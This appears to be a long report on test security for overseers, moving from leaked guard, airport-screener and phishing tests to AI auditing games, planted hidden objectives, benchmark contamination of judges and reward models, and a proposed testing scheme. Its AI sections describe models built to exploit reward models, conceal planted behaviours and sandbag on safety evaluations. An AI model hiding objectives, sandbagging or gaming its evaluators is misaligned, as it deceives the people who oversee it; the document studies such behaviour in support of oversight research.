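Several current and former guards told the inspectors that leaks had been going on since the mid-1980s. They said that guards had learned which building and wall the attackers would target, and that managers had replaced scheduled participants with better-prepared ones. The inspectors found this testimony credible but had no documents to confirm it. Two employees accused of involvement denied it. They said the guards' employer concentrated its training on the site's most vulnerable places, which the exercises also targeted, so a guard could easily mistake sensible training for a leak.

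Both explanations predict that guards will do well at the expected target. An unannounced exercise at an equally vulnerable building, chosen by someone outside the company, would help distinguish the two explanations, because leaked information about one building would not help guards at another. The company that supplied the guards also helped plan the tests, and the inspectors recommended stronger barriers between the two jobs.

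Y-12 had another leak in 2012, this time of a written test. Federal inspectors had come to examine the guard force after an intrusion at the site. The night before the test, an inspector found a copy in a guard supervisor's patrol vehicle. According to the DOE Office of Inspector General's *Review of the Compromise of Security Test Materials* (2012), the inspectors had sent the questions and answers to the site's operating contractor to check their accuracy, and the contractor had passed them to the guard company. An officer there emailed them to shift captains to help prepare their guards, and the captains passed them on.

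The guard company's staff said they had taken the document for a training aid and had not meant to cheat. The inspector general doubted this, since the document was labelled as a test and one email warned that guards shouldn't have the questions "in hand during an audit". But the questions resembled those the guards were already practising on, which made the excuse possible. The contractor had received the test because federal officials at such sites often didn't know enough about guard operations to check it. A company with only a few people who understand its AI systems may face the same difficulty, because the people best able to check the test questions are also the people it needs to test.

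### Covert tests at airport checkpoints

Covert tests depend on surprise, which the TSA has repeatedly had trouble preserving. According to AviationPros' *Investigation looks at airport-screener testing* (2007), screeners in San Francisco and Jackson, Mississippi, had advance notice of undercover tests in 2003 and 2004.

A wider leak followed in April 2006, while government inspectors were testing security at 14 airports. They had reached the third airport when a TSA office emailed about 388 users a warning that described their methods and one inspector's appearance. A senior official recalled the message within 14 minutes, but at least 187 employees received it, four of them at airports still to be tested. Nobody told the inspectors, who could otherwise have changed their methods. The DHS Office of Inspector General's *Investigation Concerning TSA's Compromise of Covert Testing Methods*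 (2009) concluded that advance notice distorts results and makes them useless for comparing airports. The TSA denied that the email had compromised the tests and pointed out that airport police had already alerted others to the testing.

The TSA could later estimate how much such problems raised its scores, because staff at each airport and visiting teams from headquarters ran the same test scenarios. GAO's *TSA Improved Covert Testing but Needs to Conduct More Risk-Informed Tests* (2019) analysed about 15,600 of these tests over 18 months. In each half-year, screeners at checkpoints caught more of the threats when local staff ran the test. The detection rates are secret, but the gap exceeded the limit the TSA had set for acceptable data.

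When GAO watched local tests, it saw likely reasons why their results differed from those of headquarters tests. At one airport, the official in charge of testing routinely stood at the checkpoint. At another, a screener said that colleagues recognised the tests because the staff always used the same bag. About 80 local teams built their own test items, so difficulty varied. For checked baggage, the local and headquarters results were close, perhaps because those screeners rarely see who brought the bag.

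Another TSA office has stricter rules. It tells the airport's security director about a test only immediately beforehand, tests several checkpoints at once and leaves after the first round, because news spreads quickly after that. It also excludes results from screeners it has already tested with the same item. The exclusion also makes sense because, as GAO explained in 2016, the law requires screeners who fail a covert test to retrain before returning to duty, so failing a test changes the screener being measured.

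The best-known results come from tests meant to find weaknesses. In 2015, ABC News reported that undercover testers had got mock explosives or banned weapons past screeners in 67 of 70 attempts. In testimony, the DHS Office of Inspector General called that year's results "disappointing and troubling" and noted that the testers were auditors without special training. International Airport Review relayed a failure rate of around 80% for another round. If both rounds had 70 tests, the difference would be too large to attribute to chance, but it wouldn't show that screeners had improved, because the methods are classified and the second round may have been easier.

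Secrecy can also prevent a test from teaching anything. CBS News' *A security warning, buried* reports that the Department of Homeland Security restricted a key finding from a recent round of checkpoint tests to 13 people, none of them in the leadership of the TSA, which ran the checkpoints. As a result, the TSA could not discuss the finding with the inspectors for months. A scenario can stay secret before the test, but the people who have to fix the problem need to know afterwards what the test found.

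### Simulated phishing

In a simulated phishing campaign, an organisation sends its own staff imitations of the emails that criminals use to steal passwords. People who click the link usually see a page explaining the warning signs, so a message can be both a test and a lesson. Campaigns are cheap enough to repeat with thousands of people, which makes proper experiments possible.

In *Understanding the Efficacy of Phishing Training in Practice*, Ho, Mirian and colleagues (2025) describe an eight-month phishing exercise at UC San Diego Health. They sent ten simulated phishing messages to more than 19,500 employees. Those who clicked got one of several kinds of training or, in the control group, none. On average, the trained groups' failure rate was only 1.7 percentage points lower than the control group's. Most people spent a minute or less on the training page.

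The choice of message affected click rates far more. 1.8% of recipients clicked on a request to update their Outlook password, but 30.8% clicked on a supposed change to the vacation policy. An organisation that sent the vacation message in January and the password message in June could report a 94% fall in clicks even if its staff had learned nothing.

Employees who completed an interactive lesson were less likely to click later, but they had chosen to complete it and may have been more careful to begin with. An earlier experiment, *Phishing in Organizations* (Lain, Kostiainen and Čapkun, 2022), followed more than 14,000 employees of a large company for 15 months and found that this kind of training didn't make them more resistant and may have made them more likely to click.

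The US National Institute of Standards and Technology has developed a scale for the difficulty of phishing messages, based on the number of visible warning signs and how well the message fits the recipient's work. Rozema and Davis (2025) used it in an experiment with 12,511 employees of a financial technology company, and found click rates of 7% for easy messages and 15% for hard ones. Training had no significant effect in this experiment either. The scale can prevent the crudest mistakes in matching messages by difficulty, but messages with the same rating may still differ in difficulty.

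A safer way to measure a trend is to send each message to a random half of the staff in each period. Suppose half the staff get message A in January and message B in June, and the others get them in the opposite order. If clicks on A fall from 20% to 16% and clicks on B from 8% to 6%, the average fall is 3 points, and a difference in difficulty between the messages can't explain it. If everyone had received A first and B second, the rate would have fallen from 20% to 6%. One weakness of the design is that colleagues may warn each other about a message between January and June.

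Click rates also leave out false alarms, such as genuine requests from patients or customers that a wary employee reports or ignores.

### Auditing games for AI models

In an auditing game, one team trains an AI model to have a hidden objective and other teams try to discover it. *Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives* (Marks, Treutlein et al., 2025) describes one such game. The model in this game had learned to exploit errors in reward models, the programs that score a language model's answers during training. It did whatever it predicted those programs would rate highly, including things its own training had never rewarded.

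Four teams investigated the model without knowing its objective or how the researchers had trained it. Three found the objective, using methods that included searching the training data and examining the model's internal workings. The fourth, which could only exchange messages with the model, did not. This is good evidence that people can uncover a hidden objective, but four attempts are too few to estimate the success rate precisely. The 95% confidence interval runs from about 19% to 99%. It is also unclear whether the fourth team would have succeeded with the same access as the others.

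Once a team has learned the answer, nobody can test that team on the model again. The team can still use the model for practice by going back to see which clues it missed. In a second study, Marks and colleagues similarly tried eight auditing techniques on the model while knowing its objective. This showed what evidence each technique could produce, but not whether somebody who didn't know the answer would have recognised it.

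A larger collection of models helps less if the planted behaviours repeat. The *AuditBench* collection has 56 models but only 14 behaviours. Suppose each behaviour appears in four models, and a human team plays ten games with randomly chosen models and learns the answer after each one. The next new model then has a 46% chance of having a behaviour the team already knows about. A collection should also include models with nothing planted, to measure false alarms.

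### Scores against an improving adversary

Attackers learn from exercises too, so a defence can improve every year and still win no more often. A simple model, similar to the one behind chess ratings, makes the probability that the defence wins

P = 1 / (1 + e^(a − d)),

where d is the defenders' strength and a is the attackers' strength. Only the difference counts. If both sides gain one point, P stays the same, so results between the current teams can't reveal whether both have improved or neither has.

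Suppose the two sides start equal and each gains one point in a year. The table shows how often the defence would win in each pairing.

| | Last year's attackers | This year's attackers |
|---|---|---|
| Last year's defence | 50% | 27% |
| This year's defence | 73% | 50% |

An organisation that only holds an annual exercise sees 50% both times. To see that its defence has improved, it also has to test this year's defence against last year's attackers, who serve as a fixed reference opponent, much as anchor items link two forms of a written test. It still needs the result against current attackers, because that is closer to the danger it now faces.

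If the attacker is an AI model, the organisation can rerun the exact version later with the same instructions and computing budget. Human attackers are harder to keep constant because they remember earlier exercises and improve. The nearest equivalent is to have new attackers with similar training carry out a written scenario with the same tools and rules. The NRC's design basis threat could have served this purpose for nuclear plants, but the agency has revised it over the years, and the early exercises left parts of it out.

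Defenders who practise against a fixed opponent can learn its habits, just as test takers can learn the patterns of an item generator. An organisation therefore needs several reference opponents and should keep some of them out of training. Different kinds of opponent are useful too, because the model's assumption that a stronger defence is stronger against every opponent may not hold in practice. Defenders who have trained for one kind of attack may do worse against another.

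Measuring the improvement in the table takes many exercises. An organisation would need about 33 exercises against the reference opponent in each year to distinguish a win rate of 73% from one of 50% with 95% confidence. At Y-12's prices, that would have cost between $1.7 million and $2.8 million a year. An AI attacker can repeat an attack far more cheaply, but the defenders will remember it if they are human overseers.

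## AI judges and auditors trained on their own benchmarks

An AI overseer may be a judge or an auditor. A judge is a language model that grades other models' answers, usually by picking the better of two. An auditor is an AI agent that investigates a model for hidden faults. After a test, developers can restore an earlier copy of either, which is impossible with a human overseer such as a guard or a radiologist. But they can also train either on thousands of test items, so an oversight benchmark can quickly become training data.

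### How a scored test becomes a training environment

In reinforcement learning, a model attempts a task many times, a program scores each attempt, and training makes the kinds of attempts that score well more likely. This works for any task a program can score, including an oversight test, because the test comes with an answer key. If an item contains a bug, the program can give an AI reviewer one point for flagging the item and none for passing it. For a sound item, the program does the reverse.

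*On the Shelf Life of Fine-Tuned LLM-Judges* (Singh, Xu and colleagues, 2025) describes how judges are trained. Each training example is a question, two answers and the correct verdict. Reinforcement learning can use these examples directly. Other methods first have a stronger model write several explanations, each ending in a verdict, and use the correct verdict to sort them into good and bad examples. Both approaches take their training signal from the answer key, so a benchmark published with its key can also be used as a training set.

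This training also teaches the reviewer how common faults are in the benchmark. Suppose 90% of the items are faulty, and a reviewer with a d′ of 2 loses one point for every mistake. By the threshold formula given earlier, the reviewer earns the most reward by flagging 98% of the faulty items and 54% of the sound ones. If it kept that threshold in a job where faults are rare, it would raise false alarms on more than half of all cases. A trainer can correct this by changing the mix of items or the rewards, but needs some idea of how common faults are in the real job.

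### Transluce's plan for oversight assistants

Transluce, a research lab that builds tools for studying AI models, sets out a plan in *Foundation Models for Oversight* to train specialised oversight assistants on a very large scale. The lab's argument is based partly on the fact that many oversight questions are hard to answer but easy to check. For example, finding a prompt that makes a model misbehave can take a long search, but running the prompt shows whether it works.

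Transluce wants to write such checks as short computer programs. One example tests for sandbagging, or deliberately doing worse on a test. The program generates 20 tasks and gives them to the model with and without a label that mentions a safety evaluation. A judge rates the replies from 0 to 10, and the program reports whether the label lowered the ratings by more than 1.5 points. Transluce proposes to have an AI write about 100,000 programs based on published experiments, run each on about 10,000 inputs, and train the assistant to predict the results. Reinforcement learning would then teach it to search for rare cases, such as the kinds of tasks on which a model sandbags.

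Transluce argues that this training data can't be wrong because every result comes from running a program. But when the program relies on a judge, the result only records what the judge decided. An assistant could learn to find replies that a weak judge mistakes for misbehaviour, and be rewarded as if the misbehaviour were real.

The proposed reward offers some protection. If the assistant has to find a prompt x that leads the model to give a response y, its reward is the average of

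log P₀(x) + log P(y | x) − log Q(x, y) + λJ,

where P₀(x) measures how natural the prompt is, P(y | x) is the probability that the model gives that response, and Q(x, y) is the probability that the assistant proposes that pair. J is the judge's score from 0 to 1, and λ is its weight. With a λ of 5, fooling the judge completely can earn no more than 5 points. In an invented example, Transluce gives forced responses a log-probability of −13.8 and natural ones −5.2. Forcing a response to please the judge would therefore cost 8.6 points. The formula doesn't help when the response is natural and the judge is simply mistaken.

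To catch such mistakes, a cheap judge would give the assistant feedback on up to eight attempts, and a more expensive judge would score the final answer. Transluce would also test the assistant on held-out questions like those in training, then on questions drawn from what people want to know about models. Finally, people not involved in the training would rate its explanations. Their ratings matter most because two language models may miss the same mistakes. This is still a plan, and the stages are meant to show early whether the approach works.

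### Investigating 56 models with planted behaviours

The *AuditBench* collection could serve as a training environment for auditors. Sheshadri and colleagues made its 56 models by training each of 14 behaviours into four copies of Llama 3.3 70B, an open model. They trained two of the copies on conversations that showed the behaviour, and the other two on 40,000 invented documents that described it. They then taught all four not to confess by training them on examples of successful concealment. They also penalised one copy in each pair for confessing, which hid the behaviour better.

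The investigator agent ran on Claude Haiku 4.5, a small model from 2025, so current models would probably do better. It could chat with the model under investigation in all 13 set-ups and had an extra tool in 12 of them. At the end it named ten possible behaviours, and another language model checked whether any of them was right. Running the agent 16 times for each model and set-up produced 11,648 investigations, far more than human teams could carry out.

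The table shows the success rates for some of the set-ups. In the three best, a helper model wrote many varied prompts and gave the agent all the results.

| Extra tool | Success rate |
|---|---|
| None (chat only) | 35.5% |
| Model continues plain text, with helper | 58.0% |
| Model writes the user's next message, with helper | 53.2% |
| Agent supplies the start of the model's reply, with helper | 51.6% |
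| Transcripts from Petri, an automated tester | 30.9% |
| Changes to the model's internal state to make it more honest | 22.3% |

The agent's success depended about as much on how a model had been trained as on which tool the agent used. Averaged across tools, it succeeded in 51.3% of runs on models trained on documents and shown only examples of concealment, but in 22.2% on models trained on conversations and penalized for confessing. The best tool exceeded 80% on both kinds of document-trained model, but on the hardest group no tool beat plain chat by more than 2.1 points, and nine of the twelve did worse.

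The best tool also depended on the behaviour. The agent discovered deference to users who are wrong in 41 of 64 runs with Petri's transcripts and in 17 with chat alone. When the behaviour was withholding information that might help someone harm animals, the agent succeeded in 60 of 64 runs with chat alone and in 37 with Petri. A developer who tried the tools on only one of these behaviours could easily pick the worse tool for the other.

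Sheshadri and colleagues set aside 12 models for developing the tools. These models covered six behaviours and both ways of planting them, and all 12 had learned concealment from examples only. The reported averages include these models, and one of the two successes that the researchers describe in detail also involves one of them. In that case, a tool that reads the model's internal features raised the success rate from 1 in 16 runs to 8 in 16.

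On average, tools that read or change a model's internal state helped only on document-trained models that hadn't received penalties. The developers may have fitted the tools to the kind of model they worked with, or the penalised models may be harder. Researchers could investigate this by taking the 28 models without penalties and comparing each tool's advantage over chat on the 12 development models with its advantage on the other 16. Overfitting can't be the whole explanation, since the best tool did almost as well on document-trained models with penalties (82.6%) as on those without (86.6%).

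### Splitting by behaviour and by construction method

The researchers used *AuditBench* to compare tools and did not train the investigator on it. If someone did, the score could rise without any improvement in auditing. An agent that had only memorised the 14 behaviours could name ten of them at random in every run, without asking the model any questions. It would be right in 71% of runs, more than any tool in the table.

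A random split of the models wouldn't prevent this. If half of the 56 go into training, about 89% of the test models have a behaviour that the agent has already met in another model. Holding out whole behaviours removes this advantage, but the agent could still learn signs that document training leaves in every model. A developer therefore has to hold out construction methods as well:

| | Made from documents | Made from conversations |
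|---|---|---|
| Seven practised behaviours | Training (14 models) | New method (14 models) |
| Seven other behaviours | New behaviours (14 models) | Both new (14 models) |

The models in the bottom right most closely resemble a real model with an unknown fault, though they are still artificial. The score on them will be imprecise because they cover only seven behaviours. If the success rate varies between behaviours with a standard deviation of 30 points, an average over seven has a standard error of about 11 points however many times the agent runs, so a more precise score requires more behaviours.

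*AuditBench* also includes only models with a planted behaviour, and an agent with ten guesses has little reason to avoid wrong ones. Any training environment built from it would need models with no planted behaviour and a penalty for wrong accusations, or the agent would learn to accuse every model of something.

### A tool that learned from other planted behaviours

Shenoy, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Introspection Adapters*, trained an auditing tool on planted behaviours and then tried it on *AuditBench*. The tool, called an adapter, is a small set of extra weights that developers add to a model so that the model describes its own unusual behaviour. The team first made about 600 models with known behaviours in six categories, such as inserting errors only when asked to fix spelling. They then trained a single adapter to make each model report its behaviour, and trained it further to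 prefer accurate reports to invented ones.

With this adapter, the investigator agent succeeded in 59% of runs on *AuditBench*, although the adapter hadn't been trained on those models. Shenoy and colleagues report 53% for the next-best tool, but *AuditBench* itself now gives 58.0% for its best tool, which would make the lead negligible. Even so, matching the best tool on unfamiliar models is good evidence of transfer. The adapter also worked on a different kind of tampering, in which nine models had learned to answer harmful requests written in code, and identified the behaviour at least once in seven of them.

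Experiments on a smaller model show how much a test on familiar kinds of item can overstate this. Increasing the number of training categories from one to seven raised the rate of correct reports on held-out behaviours from the same categories from 20.5% to 64.4%. On *AuditBench*, the rate rose from 1.9% to 10.0% with five categories and then stopped rising. The *AuditBench* models had learned not to confess, so some of the gap reflects harder items rather than a failure to transfer. But a developer who looked only at the held-out behaviours would have seen continued improvement after *AuditBench* scores had stopped rising.

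Because of its training, the adapter also tended to report the behaviours it had trained on when examining models that had none of them. The team tested it on two models that the UK AI Security Institute and its partners had trained to sandbag. It reported some kind of sandbagging in 33.0% of responses from these models and in 15.8% from *AuditBench* models that weren't sandbagging. A single report of sandbagging would therefore only about double the odds that the model was sandbagging.

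Test results also influenced the training. The team chose the six categories because they gave the best overall performance, and used a different mix for the sandbagging test because it worked better there. They compared mixes directly on *AuditBench*, so that benchmark served partly as a development set. Testing on a few new behaviours would give a cleaner estimate.

### Judges on new formats, questions and answers

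A judge trained on one kind of grading may do badly on another. *An Empirical Study of LLM-as-a-Judge for LLM Evaluation* (2024) tested four trained judges on each other's test sets. Each did about as well as GPT-4, then a leading model, on its own kind of test, but much worse on the others. Judges trained to choose between two answers failed badly at grading a single answer, and vice versa.

Some trained judges also do well on data outside their training set. *JudgeLM* (2023) describes one that did so on ToxicChat, a set of toxic and harmless messages. Its flags were correct more often than those of OpenAI's specialised moderation system, and its overall accuracy was similar. This result comes from only one outside dataset, so it doesn't show how the judge would handle other formats.

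Singh, Xu and colleagues separated two changes that usually happen together: new questions and new models writing the answers. They used mathematics problems and multiple-choice questions with known solutions. For each problem, they paired a correct and an incorrect answer from the same model, so that a judge couldn't succeed by recognising a better model's style. The judge got credit only if it chose the correct answer in both orders, because judges often favour whichever answer comes first.

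In one study, three judges were each trained in three ways on answers from older, weaker models. On the mathematics problems, all nine combinations did worse when newer, stronger models had written the answers. Retraining on the newer models' answers helped every time, by up to 7.6 points. Unfamiliarity explains part of the drop, because almost all the judges trained on the stronger models' answers also did worse on the weaker models' answers. The stronger models' answers may also be harder to judge.

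Nearly all the judges also did worse on new questions than on questions from their training, even though the answers were new in both cases. Ordinary held-out items, which pair new questions with answers from the same models, would therefore reveal only part of the problem. Singh, Xu and colleagues recommend retraining judges as the models they grade improve. The test needs answers from the newer models at the same time, or the judge's score will stay high while its accuracy on current models falls.

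### Prompts shared with RewardBench

Reward models have the same weakness, and there are documented cases of test data leaking into their training. *RewardBench* (2024) is a public test in which each item has a prompt, a better answer and a worse one, and the reward model is right if it scores the better answer higher. *RewardBench* warned from the start that some models might have trained on its sources. It also left open whether a high score leads to better results when developers use the reward model for training.

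In October 2024, a reward model from Skywork AI held first place on *RewardBench*. Liu, Zeng and colleagues (2024) explain in *Skywork-Reward* that the *RewardBench* team then told them their training data overlapped with the test. The table shows the results of a search for shared strings of words in three widely used datasets and in Skywork's cleaned version.

| Training dataset | *RewardBench* prompts with a match | Matching prompts in the dataset |
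|---|---|---|
| Preference 700K | 800 | 15,349 |
| Nectar | 381 | 2,394 |
| Skywork, original | 673 | 5,402 |
| Skywork, cleaned | 460 | 445 |

Skywork probably hadn't copied the test. Most of the matching prompts came from a dataset written by the language model Llama 3.1 405B, and the *RewardBench* team suspects that this model had seen the prompts in training. If so, the test questions passed unintentionally from one model's training data into another's.

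The effect on the scores is less clear. When Liu and colleagues removed the matching pairs from the main source and retrained their two reward models, the scores rose slightly, from 93.8 to 94.3 and from 92.5 to 93.1. If the leak had inflated the scores, removing it should have lowered them. They suggest that the removed pairs rewarded different qualities from the test. A shared prompt also reveals less than a shared item, because the answers differ. But the judges that Singh, Xu and colleagues tested did benefit from knowing the questions, so a leak of prompts alone may not be harmless.

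Skywork may also have fitted its reward models to *RewardBench* in another way. The team compared eight training formulas by their scores on the benchmark, and later raised the larger model's score to 96.8 by filtering the data further. They didn't release that version at the time, and wrote that the high scores might reflect overfitting instead of a better reward model.

Results on a newer test show why the doubt is reasonable. *Skywork-Reward-V2* (2025) compares reward models trained on different public datasets. One trained on the Prometheus2 dataset scored 86.0 on *RewardBench* but 51.0 on its successor, RewardBench 2. Another, trained on a dataset for the OLMo 2 models, scored 84.2 and 66.7. The second test is harder, so lower scores are expected, but the two models' ranking also reversed. The reversal could come from overfitting to the older test or from a difference in what the tests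 cover.

Later benchmarks have tried to avoid leaks by choosing their sources carefully. *Probing Preference Representations* (2025) describes a test that draws on validation sets, the parts of a dataset that developers normally leave out of training. The test items come from PKU-SafeRLHF, which is also one of the sources of Preference 700K. A reward model trained on Preference 700K may not have been trained on the test items, but it will have been trained on other examples from the same dataset.

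### Giving every system the same practice

A model trained on the kind of task a benchmark tests has an advantage even if none of the benchmark's items have leaked. In *Training on the Test Task Confounds Evaluation and Emergence*, Dominguez-Olmedo, Dorner and Hardt (2025) show that such training distorts comparisons between models, though they do not regard it as cheating. One family of models may look better than another only because its developers included more of the task in training. To correct for this, they train every model on the same task-relevant data before comparing them, the train-before-test method mentioned earlier.

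*Train-before-Test Harmonizes Language Model Rankings* (Zhang, Dominguez-Olmedo and Hardt, 2026) applied the method to 61 models and 24 benchmarks. Benchmarks meant to measure similar skills often rank models differently, and equal tuning before the test made the rankings agree more closely. It may also improve developers' incentives. *Leaderboard Incentives* analyses benchmarks as a game between developers and finds that current benchmarks produce no stable outcome, meaning one in which no developer gains by changing strategy. Under mild conditions, equal tuning produces exactly one stable outcome, which ranks the models by their underlying quality.

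Choosing the practice material is difficult. Wang and Heckel (2026), in *Test-time RL alignment exposes task familiarity artifacts in LLM benchmarks*, gave one small model 1,000 practice examples from different sources, and its score on a mathematics test varied by more than 16 points depending on the source. They propose a method that needs almost no outside data:

1. The model practises on a single item with a known answer, mainly to learn the format.
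2. It then answers the benchmark's questions many times, without access to the answer key.
3. Reinforcement learning rewards each answer that agrees with the model's own most common answer.

Wang and Heckel used the method to compare Qwen2.5-Math, a 7-billion-parameter mathematics model, with versions that other teams had trained further. In published results, those versions scored 27 points higher on average. After every model had gone through the same practice, the gap almost disappeared, and the original model beat several of the others. The DeepSeek-R1-Distill versions, which had learned from a much stronger model, kept a clear lead, so the method can leave a real advantage intact.

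Practising on the test questions could have inflated the scores, even without the answers. To check, the researchers let the models practise on half of the questions and compared their scores on the two halves. The scores were nearly the same.

Wang and Heckel conclude that much of the reported progress came from familiarity with the task rather than better reasoning. Their conclusion is supported by the fact that the method gives the model very little new information. If a model answers a yes-or-no question correctly in 60% of tries, the majority answer from 15 independent tries is right 79% of the time, so rewarding the majority answer makes the model more consistent. But greater consistency is also useful in real work, and some people would call it an improvement in skill.

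The comparison covers mainly mathematics and models with 1.5 or 7 billion parameters, which are tiny by current standards. The scores before practice came from earlier papers, so differences in how teams ran the tests may explain part of the gap. In a separate experiment on medical diagnosis, models that initially scored poorly became about as accurate as doctors after practice.

The method may work less well for oversight. If an AI reviewer notices a kind of fault in 40% of tries, the majority of 15 tries is right only 21% of the time, and practising on the majority answers would teach it to miss that fault more often. An oversight benchmark would need practice items with real answers, from a source that is equally new to every reviewer.

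Equal practice also shows only which reviewer would be better after the same preparation, which is useful to a company that plans to train whichever one it chooses. Zhang and colleagues note that direct testing is still useful for finding out how well a model works as it is. A company that will use a reviewer without further training should test it directly.

### Resetting copies and tracing leaks

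A developer can save a copy of an AI reviewer, test the reviewer on the sealed pool, then delete the tested version and resume from the saved copy, which has never seen the items. The same 50 items can therefore measure the reviewer before and after training, and an untrained copy can serve as a control that differs only in training. People, by contrast, get practice from the first test. The developer must also reset any notes or memory files that the reviewer keeps between tasks. Developers still remember the scores, though, and can overfit to them unless they limit their queries or use something like the reusable holdout.

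A company can also use copies of the reviewer to get both training and measurement from the same items, a method called cross-validation. Suppose it has 200 items and divides them into four sets of 50. It trains four copies, each on three of the sets, and tests each copy on the set it hasn't seen. Together, the tests cover all 200 items. If the copies get 75% right overall, the standard error is about 3 points, compared with 6 points if the company had set aside 50 items and tested one copy.

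The result describes the training method rather than any particular trained copy of the reviewer. If the company then trains a final reviewer on all 200 items, no unseen items remain for testing that reviewer. The company also still needs a separate transfer set, because all 200 items come from the same generator.

It is harder to know what an AI reviewer has seen before the test than what a human reviewer has seen. A person who has come across an item can usually say so, and a company knows which training sessions its staff attended. A language model can't reliably report what was in its training data, and the Skywork case suggests that test items can enter that data through text written by another model. The search that found the overlap looked for shared strings of at least seven words, so it would miss a reworded prompt. A company that buys its AI reviewer from an outside developer usually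 can't search the training data.

Publication makes this worse over time. Sheshadri and colleagues released their models, training data and descriptions of all 14 behaviours so that others could build on them. Future investigator models may learn the list from the web, and the memorised guesses described above could then work even if nobody had trained those models on the benchmark. When a developer updates the reviewer, the new version may have this knowledge, so the old version's results don't carry over to it.

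The safest items are those written after the model's training data was collected. The company also has to keep them away from any service that may train on submitted text, because they could end up in the training data for the next version. For items already in use, the company can compare the reviewer's score on them with its score on newly written ones, as researchers did with GSM1k.

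## A testing scheme that keeps training and measurement apart

The eight rules below are a proposal for combining the safeguards from the earlier sections in one scheme. None of the airports, regulators or AI developers described so far uses all eight together. The scheme is meant to measure whether training makes a group of overseers better at catching real faults, while leaving most test items free for practice.

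### The eight rules

1. Keep three sets of items: a practice pool, a sealed pool drawn at random from the same supply, and a transfer set of real past cases or items from another generator. With only one set, OpenAI would not have noticed that CriticGPT improved more on inserted bugs than on natural ones.
2. Test before each round of training, as airlines do with first-look manoeuvres, because a score taken straight after practice shows only that the practice worked.
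3. Give the sealed pool and the transfer set to a custodian who neither trains nor manages the overseers. At the Y-12 weapons complex, the company that supplied the guards also helped plan their tests, and two guards saw the scenarios the day before.
4. Move items from the sealed pool to the practice pool, never back. Baggage screeners practised and were scored on the same threat images, so their airport couldn't tell whether they had become more skilled.
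5. Hide some test cases in normal work, since laboratories got about four times as many unacceptable results on disguised blood samples as on samples they knew were tests.
6. Before the first test, fix the number of times anyone may look at sealed results. On a 50-item test, the best of five equally good methods can look 7.5 points better than it is.
7. Report the results on practised, fresh and transfer items separately, because family physicians gained only about 40% as much on rewritten questions as on the originals.
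8. State in advance when the test will end, because the screeners' scores became less reliable as hit rates rose towards the maximum.

### The custodian's job

Most of these rules depend on somebody enforcing them. Sacramento State's *Test Security* quotes the 1999 edition of the main American testing standards, which made test users responsible for protecting test materials "at all times". NCME (2019) also asked organisations that sponsor or require tests to insist on procedures for preventing and handling leaks.

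Bodies that certify professionals separate testing from teaching. The 2021 draft revision of the National Commission for Certifying Agencies' *Standards for the Accreditation of Certification Programs* bars anyone who has had access to confidential exam items from exam-preparation work for a "reasonable period" afterwards. The length of this period depends on how much the person saw, how often the items change and how many there are.

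The international standard for certifying people used to require trainers to wait two years before examining people they had trained, according to the Singapore Accreditation Council's *ISO/IEC 17024:2012 Checklist*. ISO/IEC's *Conformity assessment* (2025), a draft of the edition published in March 2026, has no fixed waiting period. It lets trainers examine their own trainees if the certifying body can show how it controls conflicts of interest and protects confidentiality.

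If a company rotates its test items, former custodians can start training overseers once none of the items they have seen is still used for measurement, so the company doesn't need to set a waiting period.

The NRC recommends that people who prepare an examination see only the parts they are responsible for. This also makes staffing easier, because NRC's *Operator Licensing Program Feedback* (2025) says that instructors who know part of an examination may still teach applicants in refresher classes, as long as they don't know the examination's content on the subjects they teach. Similarly, someone who prepares sealed items on billing code could teach reviewers about security checks.

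Trainers can write some of the items, as long as they don't know which ones the custodian seals. The NRC does not treat instructors as knowing the examination if they add ten questions to the bank without knowing whether they will be used. If the custodian seals 120 of 520 items at random, a trainer who wrote ten items will have written about two or three of the sealed ones, but one who wrote 200 will have written about 46, which is far too many.

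The custodian also has to show that nobody has altered the test. Cruz and Aji suggest publishing a digital fingerprint of the encrypted items beforehand, a short code that would no longer match if anyone changed the file. If the organisers find a scoring error, they disclose it, correct it and score everyone again. Such errors can hide large differences between models. In a study Cruz and Aji cite, two models made the same number of mistakes on the original GSM8K mathematics benchmark, but on the corrected version one made eight times as many as the other.

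Testers also need to record which items each overseer has seen, because people can stay in a job long enough to meet the same items again. HumRRO, an American research organisation, noted that US Air Force candidates for technical sergeant could take the same knowledge test four to seven times.

The custodian needs a broad definition of a leak. Under the NRC's definition, any activity, intentional or not, compromises an examination if it made the examination unfair or inconsistent, or would have if nobody had detected it. Plants must report any sign of a problem immediately, and the NRC may then change the examination, cancel it or void the results. A company that adopts this definition should make clear that it won't punish people for reporting mistakes. Otherwise they may keep quiet, as many of the missile officers did.

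### A worked example with forty reviewers

Suppose a company has 40 people who review an AI agent's code, and 600 items that each contain a known fault. It puts 400 of these items in the practice pool, 120 in the sealed pool and 80 in the transfer set. Sound items, which are not counted in the 600, make up half of every test. They come from finished work that has caused no trouble but could still contain a fault, so the custodian should check any that reviewers flag.

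The company tests everyone at the start, after six months and after a year, each time before a new round of training.

| Test | Fresh sealed items | Transfer items | Practised items |
|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 40 | 40 | None |
| Month 6 | 40 | None | 40 |
| Month 12 | 40 | 40 | 40 |

Each test uses up 40 sealed items, so the sealed pool lasts 18 months, until the fourth test is due. Straight after each test, those 40 items join the practice pool with answers and explanations. The first 40 transfer items stay out of training until the third test is over, because feedback on them could make reviewers familiar with their source.

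In each test, a reviewer sees 30 of the 40 sealed items. If the hit rate is 75%, the standard error for one reviewer is

√(0.75 × 0.25 / 30) ≈ 0.079,

or about 8 points. For the whole group, with 1,200 answers, it is about 1.3 points if the answers are independent. But they aren't, because all of them concern the same 40 items, and another 40 might have been harder. If hit rates on individual items have a standard deviation of 20 points, as assumed earlier, the group's standard error is about 3.4 points. The change between two tests then has a 95% margin of error of about 9 points, so a rise from 75% to 83% might only mean that the second set was easier.

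Trying out the items on outsiders would narrow the margin far more than adding reviewers would. If ten people from outside the company try all 120 sealed items in random order, and the custodian adjusts each test for how hard they found its items, the margin falls to about 6 points. This assumes that items the outsiders find hard are also hard for the reviewers. The same ten people have to try every item, because otherwise differences in their skill would look like differences in difficulty.

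With a control group, the company can tell whether the training caused an improvement. It could give a new course to a randomly chosen half of the reviewers after the first test and to the other half six months later. Both halves get the same sealed items at the second test, so item difficulty doesn't affect the comparison. If reviewers' long-run hit rates have a standard deviation of 8 points, the difference between the halves has a margin of error of about 7 points.

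The scheme can't rank individual reviewers, because two reviewers' scores on a single test have to differ by about 22 points before chance is unlikely to explain the gap. With the same spread of skill, the reliability of the scores is about 0.5. Raising it to 0.8 would require 117 faulty items per reviewer, which is almost the entire sealed pool.

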